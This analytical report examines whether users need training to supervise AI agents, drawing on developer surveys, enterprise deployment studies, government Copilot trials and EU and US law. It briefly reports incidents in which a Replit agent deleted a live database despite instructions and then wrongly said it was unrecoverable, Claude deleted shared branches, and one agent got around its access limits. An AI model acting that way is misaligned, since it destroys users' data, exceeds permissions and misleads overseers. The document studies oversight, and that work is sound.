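Only 25% of respondents said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, while 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. Those who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often, with a correlation of −0.53. Careful reading may have helped them catch bugs, or people who see themselves as careful may have given the more flattering answer to both questions. People who rarely check may also not know how many bugs they have accepted.

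Of the 41 respondents with at least eight years of programming experience, 21 said they read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. The habit may come with experience, or people who learned to program before AI may have kept it.

During the observed sessions, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Developers who had written the critical code went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find it. Two had typed hardly any of the code but were just as quick, because their teams' shared instructions made the agent organise code in a familiar way. Another had deliberately read the name of every function. Developers' understanding reflected what they had written, read or agreed on as a team, rather than their seniority.

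This is consistent with the survey, because a veteran may usually read more carefully but still not understand an application that an agent has just built. The sessions also included only 14 developers, too few to rule out a modest advantage for senior people. If Latif and colleagues are right about shared instructions, though, a company could help its staff supervise an agent by agreeing on conventions, without making everyone read every line.

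Pricing may discourage supervision too. Many AI tools charge by the token. One developer accepted code he doubted to avoid wasting the tokens he had already used, and planned to fix any bugs later. Rejecting the code would not have recovered those tokens, but another attempt would have used more, so charging by the token still gives customers a reason to accept poor code.

Latif and colleagues recruited through their own networks and Facebook groups in one country, where the cost of AI tools may matter more than in richer countries. They surveyed participants only once, so their results can't show whether anyone became a better supervisor with practice.

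### What supervising an agent involves

Two studies describe supervision in more detail. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers experienced with coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents for about 40 minutes, asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the agents, and then analysed 102 Reddit discussions.

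Both studies found that supervision starts before the agent does anything. Their findings can be grouped into five tasks. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add discount codes:

1. Planning. She decides what the agent should build and how she will know it has finished. Can customers combine two codes? Can a discount exceed the price? Some developers write down in advance which test has to pass.
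2. Setting limits. She specifies which files the agent may change and keeps it away from the live customer database. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others left the default settings alone.
3. Monitoring. She watches for signs that the agent has gone off course, such as rewriting the whole checkout page. The developers Dhanorkar interviewed rarely did this, and relied on clues such as an unusually long run. Some of those Park observed left the agent working and did something else, which in one case could mean watching YouTube.
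4. Testing. She tries expired and misspelt codes, then checks whether the agent has changed anything she didn't ask for.
5. Recovery. She keeps a copy of the shop from before the change and knows how to restore it. If the result is wrong, she decides whether to correct the agent, fix the code herself or start again. She can also add the lesson to the agent's standing instructions so that she doesn't have to repeat it.

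A plain-language interface lets the shop owner type her request in a minute. An experienced programmer would already know how to do much of the remaining work, because planning, testing and keeping backups were part of the job before AI. The customers with the most to learn are therefore the nontechnical people vendors hope to reach with simpler products.

Even experienced developers in the interview study took shortcuts. They often treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was right, and many skimmed the results. They also tended to trust the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One described his attitude to the agent's use of an unfamiliar code library as "I never used it, so yes you are right!" His trust was poorly calibrated, because he relied on the agent most when he was least able to notice a mistake.

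Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary, since nobody can follow everything a fast agent does. How risky they are depends on the work. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which makes sense for code that nobody will rely on. Another read every line going into a larger system.

Some developers automate part of the supervision. In the Reddit discussions, people had one company's model review the work of another's, or set up tests that ran automatically after every change. Park and colleagues found that this reduced the number of checks people had to make, but somebody still had to decide what the reviewing agent should look for and when to involve a person. A vendor could build such checks into its product and save users some of this work.

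Neither study measured whether these practices led to better code, and some may just be habits. Both studies selected people who already had experience with agents, so they can't show how long a beginner would need to learn the five tasks.

### Three incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that invites people to create software by describing it in plain English. By his own account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission and expected it to obey. It deleted the application's live database anyway, then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention the case as an example of an irreversible error, but Lemkin recovered the data.

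The user needed to know that an instruction typed into a chat doesn't physically stop an agent from acting. An engineer would normally have given the agent a separate test database and kept it out of the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test and live databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code. Replit responded mainly by changing the product so that users would need less of this knowledge, as safety engineers would recommend.

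Anthropic has described two smaller incidents from its internal log. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project. Developers keep some on their own computers and share others with colleagues. The user may have meant only the private ones, but Claude deleted shared ones. A more precise request would have prevented this. So would denying the agent permission to delete anything on the shared server.

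In the other, a user told Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a group of shared computers. Claude looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. The user could have avoided the risk by giving the job's exact identifier. A colleague would probably have asked which job the user meant, and a plain-language interface encourages people to expect an agent to ask too.

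These cases partly count against the thesis. They come from inside the company that makes Claude, where staff presumably know far more about its weaknesses than ordinary customers do. Misleading advertising is therefore unlikely to have caused them. People who know an agent can misunderstand them still give it vague instructions when they are busy.

Anthropic designed auto mode to block both kinds of action. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model correctly identified the action as dangerous, then wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Someone who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users of auto mode therefore still need to know which actions can't be undone and say clearly whether they want them.

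## Surveys and case reports from companies deploying AI agents

A programmer can often test an agent's code by running it. A company that uses agents to process insurance claims or answer staff questions usually has no such test, so someone has to read the output. If an expert needs several minutes to read each case, the agent requires much more human work than a buyer would expect from the claim that users need no training.

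In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build AI agents how the agents work in practice. They interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from 86 respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot with real users. Respondents could skip any question, so some figures are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

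### How far agents go before a person steps in

Of 60 deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Most of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each part on its own but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment.

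Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. Six let their agents read data but not change it. An agent that diagnoses outages, for example, writes a report and proposes a plan, and an engineer carries it out. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when its tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

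The people who build agents evidently think someone needs to watch them. However, the number of steps an agent takes before stopping for review doesn't show how much work the review takes. Two agents may both stop after five steps, but one might need a person to glance at an email for ten seconds, while the other might need a person to read a patient's file for 20 minutes.

The limits may also have loosened since, because the interviewed teams mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. Pan and colleagues think teams may choose to keep people involved even as models improve.

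### Who does the checking

In the same survey, 74% of teams relied on people to judge whether the agent's output was correct and 52% used a second AI model, with many doing both. Only 31 teams answered this question, so the true share that relies on people could plausibly be from 57% to 86%. The answers also cover checks during development, so the 74% figure doesn't measure what share of outputs people read.

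The people who check agents' output are often experts in the work. Nurses review what the insurance agent produces, and engineers approve proposed repairs to computer systems. Pan and colleagues report that many agents' outputs take specialist knowledge to interpret. Only 18% of builders listed reducing the need for expertise from several fields as a reason for using an agent, compared with 80% who listed higher productivity. So few of them were trying to let a novice do an expert's job, which is one thing a buyer might take "no training" to mean.

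Two teams limit how many answers their experts have to review. A second model scores its confidence in each answer, and the experts check the low-scoring answers plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, the company would be unlikely to discover errors in answers that both models gave high confidence. Without this review, the insurance agent's mistakes are discovered only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

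It is harder to tell whether companies expected this work. Only 39% of teams had compared their agent with the software or people that did the job before. The rest might know that the agent answers in minutes, but hadn't measured how much it saved once someone had checked its answers.

Pan and colleagues surveyed mostly engineers, whom they reached through professional networks, an online course and events about AI agents. Engineers may not know what a salesperson told the customer or how well users were prepared. When respondents ranked their biggest challenges, none of the five categories covered user training, so the survey doesn't measure how often a lack of training caused trouble. It also concentrates on agents that reached at least a pilot, so it largely leaves out companies that bought an agent and gave up because it needed too much checking.

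### What oversight adds to an agent's cost

A buyer can estimate the cost of checking before putting an agent to work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a method for doing so called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services, so their employer benefits if companies decide that benchmark scores aren't enough. The method has three steps:

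1. Run the agent on a representative set of cases from the job it will do. For each case, record whether it succeeded, what it cost and any signal of how sure it was. The company defines success, which can include following the right procedure as well as reaching the right answer.
2. Use part of the cases to choose an oversight policy, which is a rule for when a person steps in. Compare the possible rules and pick the cheapest one that is reliable enough. The company can also set a limit on the risk of especially harmful mistakes.
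3. Freeze the rule and test it on cases that played no part in choosing it. The agent qualifies only if it still meets the target after an allowance for chance.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 medical audits from a benchmark. In one type of audit, the agent decides whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard and gives a verdict with a percentage confidence. Under the oversight policy, the hospital accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

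If c is the share of verdicts the hospital accepts unread, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct, then the reliability of the whole arrangement is

c × a + (1 − c) × h.

The researchers did not have clinicians review the cases. They assumed h was 90%, then repeated the analysis with other values. The table gives results for four of the 16 systems they tested, with a reliability target of 76%.

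| System | Correct without review | Share sent to review if reviewers are right 90% of the time | Share sent to review if reviewers are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence is a better guide to when it is wrong, so clinicians spend more of their review time on the cases that need it. When reviewers are 90% accurate, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that the hospital accepts unread are correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

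If a hospital ran 10,000 audits a year, at invented prices of $1 per audit for the agent and $40 per review by a clinician, Sonnet 5 would cost $10,000 to run and $118,400 to review. GPT-5.4 would cost the same to run but $156,800 to review, so it would cost more than Sonnet 5 even if the agent were free. A buyer who compared only accuracy and subscription prices would miss the cost of review, which is most of the total for both.

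The reviewers' skill matters as much as the choice of model. If they are right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the hospital must send them 68.8% of GPT-5.4's verdicts, which adds $118,400 a year. Training that reliably raised their accuracy from 80% to 90% would be worth buying at any price below that. But training might not achieve this, since physicians with 20 hours of instruction still followed flawed advice from GPT-4o. Part of the increase also comes from a safety margin that the researchers build into the choice of threshold, since the original rule would have passed the final test with reviewers who were right just under 81% of the time.

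The comparison between systems also depends on how each one states its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five percentages, so the hospital had few thresholds to choose from, and none was safe enough except reviewing everything. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on their own. Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, but it needed 62% review and MiniMax only 34%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

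The arrangement using GLM-5.2 did not qualify in the final test, although it scored 76.2%, just above the target, and sent only 10.9% of verdicts to clinicians. With so few reviews, its reliability depended almost entirely on the agent, and the result could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

A reviewer would also have to learn when an agent's stated confidence is unreliable. When the 16 systems answered "yes", they were right 86% of the time and reported 89% confidence on average. When they answered that a case was medically ambiguous, they were right only 34% of the time but still reported 80% confidence. A clinician who had learned from the "yes" answers to trust 80% confidence would be badly misled when an agent reported the same confidence that a case was ambiguous.

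Some correct verdicts also came from faulty work. In 22% of runs, the agent made a procedural error serious enough to disqualify the audit. Counting these runs as failures raised the average share of cases that needed review from 53% to 70% across all the targets the researchers tried. A clinician who checks only the verdict would miss such errors.

The main weakness of the results is that they depend on an assumed h. The policy sends clinicians the cases that are hardest for the agent, which may be hard for clinicians too. Clinicians would also see the agent's verdict before giving their own, which risks automation bias. Chatrath and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. They recommend measuring reviewers' performance directly. A hospital could do this by having its own clinicians review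 a few hundred audits with known answers, and it would have to repeat the first step whenever the vendor changed the model.

### Government trials of an office assistant

Several governments have recorded how ordinary staff learned to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant whose advertising the National Advertising Division reviewed. Copilot mostly drafts and summarises on request, so it needs less supervision than an agent that sends payments. But most participants were office workers without a technical background, the people to whom a claim that no training is needed appeals most.

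The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest British trial. Two of the 12 organisations that took part published their own evaluations: the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The three overlap, so their findings are not independent. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* covers a trial across more than 50 Australian agencies.

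| Evaluation | Scale | How staff learned | What staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 licences | Each organisation arranged its own support | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 licences | Mostly by teaching themselves | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | Official sessions and learning alone | 72% satisfied |
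| Digital Transformation Agency | Over 2,000 people contributed | From one to several forms of training | About an hour a day saved on a few tasks |

The Department for Work and Pensions has the most careful estimate of time saved, because it surveyed 2,535 staff without Copilot as well as 1,716 users, and adjusted for differences in jobs and enthusiasm for AI. Its findings also give the most support to vendors who say users have little to learn, since most users found Copilot intuitive and picked it up through trial and error, online material and help from colleagues. However, they did ask for job-specific training and short reference guides.

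However, users had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues, and the figures come from their own accounts of their work. The Department for Business and Trade checked such impressions by watching 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot then marked the results for accuracy, with 5 the top score.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
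|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13 | 42 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Making slides | 1.5 | 5.0 | 11 | 18.5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |

With so few people, one careless participant could change any of these scores. But the Excel result is notable because staff who kept diaries for the department estimated that Copilot saved them more than half an hour on each data analysis, while those who were observed were slower and less accurate with it. METR's programmers also overestimated their own speed.

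The diaries also suggest that checking was uneven. When the department asked 300 participants if they had seen false information presented as fact, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% weren't sure. Most of the rest didn't answer. Some of those who said no had used Copilot only to polish emails they had written themselves, a task unlikely to introduce false information. Others may have missed false statements.

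### What the training achieved

The Government Digital Service concluded that training was essential to get the benefits of Copilot, because the professions and departments least familiar and confident with AI saved the least time. That makes training reasonable to try, but the trial didn't compare trained and untrained staff. Professions also differ in many other ways. Policy staff, for instance, struggled because Copilot handled conflicting opinions badly.

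The Department for Business and Trade found that people who had spent at least two hours learning by themselves were more satisfied with Copilot and more likely to recommend it than people who had spent less. Attending the department's training sessions made no clear difference, except that attending for five hours or more was weakly linked with satisfaction. In interviews, staff called the sessions introductory and not very relevant to their jobs.

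This may mean that practising on one's own work teaches more than a lecture does, or that people who already liked Copilot spent more time exploring it. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of supervisory skill.

The Australian results have the same problem. Of participants who received at least three forms of training, 75% were confident in their ability to use Copilot, compared with 47% of those who received one. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports that more training also went with more use. A vendor would welcome both effects, but for safety it matters whether the confidence was justified, and the consultants at Boston Consulting Group had seemed overconfident after a short lesson.

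Managers couldn't necessarily make up for weak checking by their staff. In the Australian trial, 61% of managers couldn't confidently identify Copilot's output, so they wouldn't have known which documents to read more carefully. The Digital Transformation Agency also found that checking and editing that output cancelled out some of the time Copilot saved.

If the reported savings of 19 minutes a day are roughly right, a user recovers two hours of training time in a little over six working days. But some British participants said their workload kept them from learning to use the tool properly, so the organisers made very short training videos. Some Australian staff couldn't find time for training either. Buyers may therefore provide too little training even when the vendor has been honest about the need for it.

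The Australian Treasury's Copilot trial offered one introductory session and a basic online course because it lacked the resources for more, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. The results were mixed. The Australian Treasury's (2025) evaluation attributed Copilot's shortcomings mostly to the product itself, as IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reports. Participants also thought that other AI products could do more, which training would not have changed.

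### Where little training was enough

Copilot did best in these trials at summarising documents and meetings, finding information, and drafting or rewording text. In most of these tasks the user already knew what a good result looked like. Someone who asks for a politer version of her own email can quickly see whether the meaning has changed, and someone who attended a meeting can correct the summary from memory, though a colleague who missed it can't. Mistakes also did little harm, because a person normally read the text before it was used.

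Copilot did worse on slides and spreadsheets. Users can't judge a calculation by reading it, and Copilot's slides needed extra work to be presentable. In the diaries, checking took longer than usual for 30% of slide presentations made with Copilot and less time than usual for 51% of emails. Legal and policy staff also found Copilot less useful because their work depends on exact wording and context.

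The companies that Pan and colleagues studied often tried agents internally first, where mistakes did less harm and an expert was nearby. They also gave the agents narrow jobs and left the final decision to someone who could already do the work. These staff may need only a short introduction, because they learned most of what they need to supervise the agent over years in the job.

A vendor could therefore truthfully say that a clinic's experienced nurses need little training to use an agent that prepares insurance requests for them to check. The claim would stop being true if the clinic replaced the nurses with temps or let the agent submit the requests itself. It could also become false over time, as Bainbridge warned, once the clinic hired nurses who had never prepared a request by hand.

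### Vendors that sell the help as well

When companies buy an agent, they often also buy the work of adapting it. Of the 20 systems in Pan's interviews, 15 served external business customers. One team tuned the agent by hand for each customer, using that customer's feedback. Another built separate software to fit its agents into each customer's systems. A third found standard tests impractical because every customer had its own tools and conversation style.

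OpenAI and Anthropic also employ forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with large customers. This could mean that the products don't work out of the box, even if they are advertised that way, since otherwise nobody would pay for engineers to install them. It could also mean that vendors are open about the help customers need, since they can hardly sell that help while hiding the need for it.

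Both can be true, because large customers hear about the engineers during negotiations, while a small firm that signs up online gets no help from them.

The engineers that Pan and colleagues describe connect agents to a client's data, adjust the agents' instructions and test the results. The need for this work contradicts a promise of no setup. The work can also make supervision easier, for example by holding risky actions for approval. But an engineer can do all of this without teaching the client's staff to recognise a wrong answer, and may leave before the first serious mistake. A buyer could find out whether the help includes staff training as well as setup by asking how many of the contracted hours go to the people who will review the agent's work.

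Microsoft has been fairly direct about the need for training. When the Australian government published its evaluation of Copilot, Puthucode, Microsoft's head of public sector business in Australia and New Zealand, responded with an article. *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* stressed training and skills as part of wider changes in an organisation. This counts against the idea that Microsoft wants customers to believe there is nothing to learn. It is weaker evidence of what the company tells people before they buy, because the evaluation had just said that staff needed training. The Digital Transformation Agency (2024) specified training in writing prompts and in uses suited to each agency. That would improve operating skill and perhaps help staff choose suitable tasks, but checking output is a separate subject.

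### The 95% failure rate

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the claim, repeated in many news reports that year, that 95% of companies were getting no return from generative AI. The paper presents its findings as preliminary, and Pan and colleagues describe it as a study of economic viability from the point of view of business executives. The 95% figure would be strong evidence for the thesis if it were accurate and untrained users were the cause.

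The 95% failure rate depends on what counts as failure. The report says that 60% of organisations had looked into buying an AI tool built for a particular business task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production with lasting results. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot include some that considered a tool and decided against it, which isn't a failed deployment. General chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations putting them to use.

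The researchers drew on interviews, a survey of executives at conferences and a review of public announcements. Executives may not know how much time their staff save, and a company may judge a project too early or count only savings that appear in its accounts. An executive could therefore call a project a failure when its users consider it a success. In the British trials, for example, staff at the Department for Business and Trade reported saving time on most tasks, but the department found no robust evidence that this had made it more productive.

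Pan and colleagues' survey has the opposite bias because they looked for agents that had reached users. A buyer cannot learn from either study how likely a new project is to succeed.

The failure rate is even weaker evidence about training. *The GenAI Divide* mainly attributed failure to tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit into the way people worked, which are faults in the product and in how companies introduced it. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed described similar trouble with old computer systems, and with new models that broke agents designed around earlier ones. A project can fail for any of these reasons even if its users are experts. It can also count as a success while its users approve mistakes that nobody has found yet.

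## Laws on who must inform and train users

A vendor can sell an AI agent without mentioning that the people supervising it should be trained, and a company can deploy the agent without training them. The law can discourage this by requiring the vendor to explain its product, requiring the deployer to train its staff, or making one of them pay when the product does harm. Such rules reduce what a vendor gains from not mentioning training. In the earlier insurer example, a vendor that bore only 2% of its customer's losses would still do better to be open about training if it expected fines for silence to exceed about $22,300 per sale.

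### Four duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It sets separate duties for the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. Four of the Act's articles concern what users know and can do.

| Duty | Who has it | Which systems | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Vendor and deployer, each for its own staff | All | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
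| Supply instructions for use (Article 13) | Vendor | High-risk | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Vendor | High-risk | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assign competent, trained people (Article 26) | Deployer | High-risk | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for sensitive uses such as education and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The wholesaler's invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so of the four duties, only Article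 4's would cover it.

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the vendor must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or cause harm. A vendor that knew its recruitment software was less reliable for people with career breaks would have to tell buyers. The instructions must also explain how people should oversee the system. But the article doesn't require vendors to say how many hours of training users need, so a buyer could receive a complete manual and still not know how much training to budget for.

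Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it. The vendor must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The vendor can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

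The deployer must then follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The temp who approved the wholesaler's fraudulent payment had the authority but lacked the competence and training.

The Act also gives legal weight to advertising. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that a system's "intended purpose" depends partly on what the vendor says in its sales material. If a vendor advertised recruitment software to managers with no hiring experience, a regulator could ask whether the instructions and controls worked for such managers. Claiming that users need no training might therefore increase the vendor's obligations. Nobody can test this reading until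 Articles 13 and 14 apply.

### How the EU weakened and delayed the duties

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required vendors and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities and risks. This is broader than the skill of supervising AI but less demanding, since someone can know that AI makes mistakes without being able to find one in a tax return. Article 4 covers only a company's own staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, so it has never required a vendor to train its customers.

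In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They would have moved the literacy duty from companies to the EU and national authorities, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is a compromise. Companies keep the duty, but they now only have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission and national governments must help them, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

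The change is smaller than it may sound, because the old text required only a company's best efforts. If the wholesaler had emailed its clerks a ten-minute video about AI, a regulator could have asked under the old text whether they then knew enough to approve payments. Under the new text, the firm could reply that the video supported their learning. But companies must still consider their staff's experience and the context in which they use AI, so a general video may not be enough for someone who releases payments.

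The new text took effect on 27 July 2026, ending the stricter duty after almost 18 months. Regulators could not enforce Article 4 until a week later, on 3 August, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*, although private enforcement was possible earlier.

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. Many exemptions could be short because AI vendors often replace their models, but this depends on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

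### The case for and against a weaker literacy duty

The European Parliament and Council gave three reasons for the change to Article 4: a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company, it especially burdened smaller firms, and AI literacy should be a priority whatever the penalties. The first reason fits the government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which people who used it to reword their own emails needed little training. Public courses can also save money, because a thousand small firms can share one course instead of each commissioning its own.

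In a joint opinion, two EU privacy bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), opposed the Commission's original proposal. They recommended that companies keep the duty to ensure literacy, and that any public duty add to it instead of replacing it. Only the deployer knows which system its staff use and what they may approve. A public course can teach the wholesaler's clerks about automation bias, but not that their agent often misreads handwritten credit notes.

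The final law partly addresses this objection because companies and public authorities now share the work. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed it as a pragmatic adjustment, though AI Campus is a learning platform and has an interest in companies still having to educate their staff.

Lawmakers justified the change with evidence about the burden on companies. They gave none on whether AI-literate staff catch more mistakes, so it is hard to say how much safety the EU gave up. Some physicians followed flawed AI advice even after a 20-hour course, which suggests that a strict duty to train staff might have achieved less than its supporters hoped.

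### Proving that oversight failed

Regulators may struggle to enforce Article 14 of the EU AI Act even once it applies. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training and the way a screen presents information among the causes of automation bias. The vendor controls the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases a person reviews in an hour. The Act mentions automation bias only among the vendor's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers plausibly share this duty, because Article 14 helps determine what competence and training Article 26 requires.

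A single mistake rarely proves automation bias, since careful people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records such as the times people made decisions. If a recruiter approved 120 rankings in an hour, she averaged 30 seconds on each and probably didn't read the applications.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a vendor treats a hiring system as fair if it selects minority groups at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test. A recruiter who accepts the result may be trusting the system too much, or she may have sensibly noticed that picking one more woman would have made the rates equal.

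Fear of fines could also lead vendors to make users too suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a vendor might design its system so that people reject too much of its output, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions. Physicians in the earlier diagnosis trial already scored lower than the model they were using.

### *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*

US law relies more on lawsuits after someone is harmed. In a failure-to-warn claim, an injured person argues that a product was unsafe because the seller didn't give adequate warnings or instructions. The Washington Supreme Court considered such a claim in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), where the product took considerable skill to use and the buyer wasn't the user.

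Intuitive Surgical sold one of its da Vinci surgical robots to Harrison Medical Center, a hospital in Washington state. In September 2008 a urologist there used it to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The urologist had done many of these operations by conventional surgery, but this was his first unsupervised one with the robot, after two under supervision. Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and avoid patients who were obese or had previously had lower abdominal surgery. Both were true of Taylor. The operation damaged his rectum, and he suffered serious complications. He died about four years later, and his wife continued a lawsuit alleging that Intuitive's warnings and training were inadequate.

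A jury found for Intuitive in 2013. The company argued that it had warned the surgeon and did not need to warn anyone else. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a medical product can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The Washington Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital, which had bought the robot and controlled which surgeons could use it. The trial judge should have told the jury about this duty, so the court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. The court did not decide whether Intuitive's warnings or training were inadequate or had caused Taylor's injuries.

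The manager who buys an AI agent is in a position like the hospital's, because she decides who may use it and how much they practice first. A warning on the clerk's screen doesn't reach her, so by the court's reasoning a vendor would have to warn her as well. But the court was interpreting one state's product liability law in a case about a dangerous medical device, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. Warnings also have limits, since the surgeon operated on Taylor despite Intuitive's advice, and the hospital might have ignored a warning too.

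The same court later held in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly* (2022) that a drug company that advertises to patients can still meet its duty by warning their doctor. An office worker who signs up for an AI agent online has no one like a doctor to advise her, so the vendor would find it harder to argue that it had warned someone else on her behalf.

### AI software sold with disclaimers

US courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a failure-to-warn claim proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a warning would have made a difference.

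In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot. The driver was using Autopilot when he reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car killed a young woman standing by the road and badly injured her boyfriend. On claims of defective design and failure to warn, jurors assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Tesla owed about $243 million, including punitive damages. The company disputed the verdict.

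A 33% share of the losses is far above the 9.4% at which the insurer's vendor would have done better to be honest. But a company deciding what to disclose also considers how likely it is to lose in court. If only one victim in ten sued and won, the company's expected share would be about 3.3% before any punitive damages.

The victims in Miami had never agreed to Tesla's terms, and a disclaimer generally can't stop an injured bystander from suing. Disclaimers protect a seller much better when a business customer has only lost money, because US courts usually leave such losses to the contract. If the wholesaler's agent pays a fraudster, the wholesaler will probably recover only what its contract allows, which might be a few months' subscription. Failure-to-warn law therefore puts little pressure on vendors of AI for routine office work.

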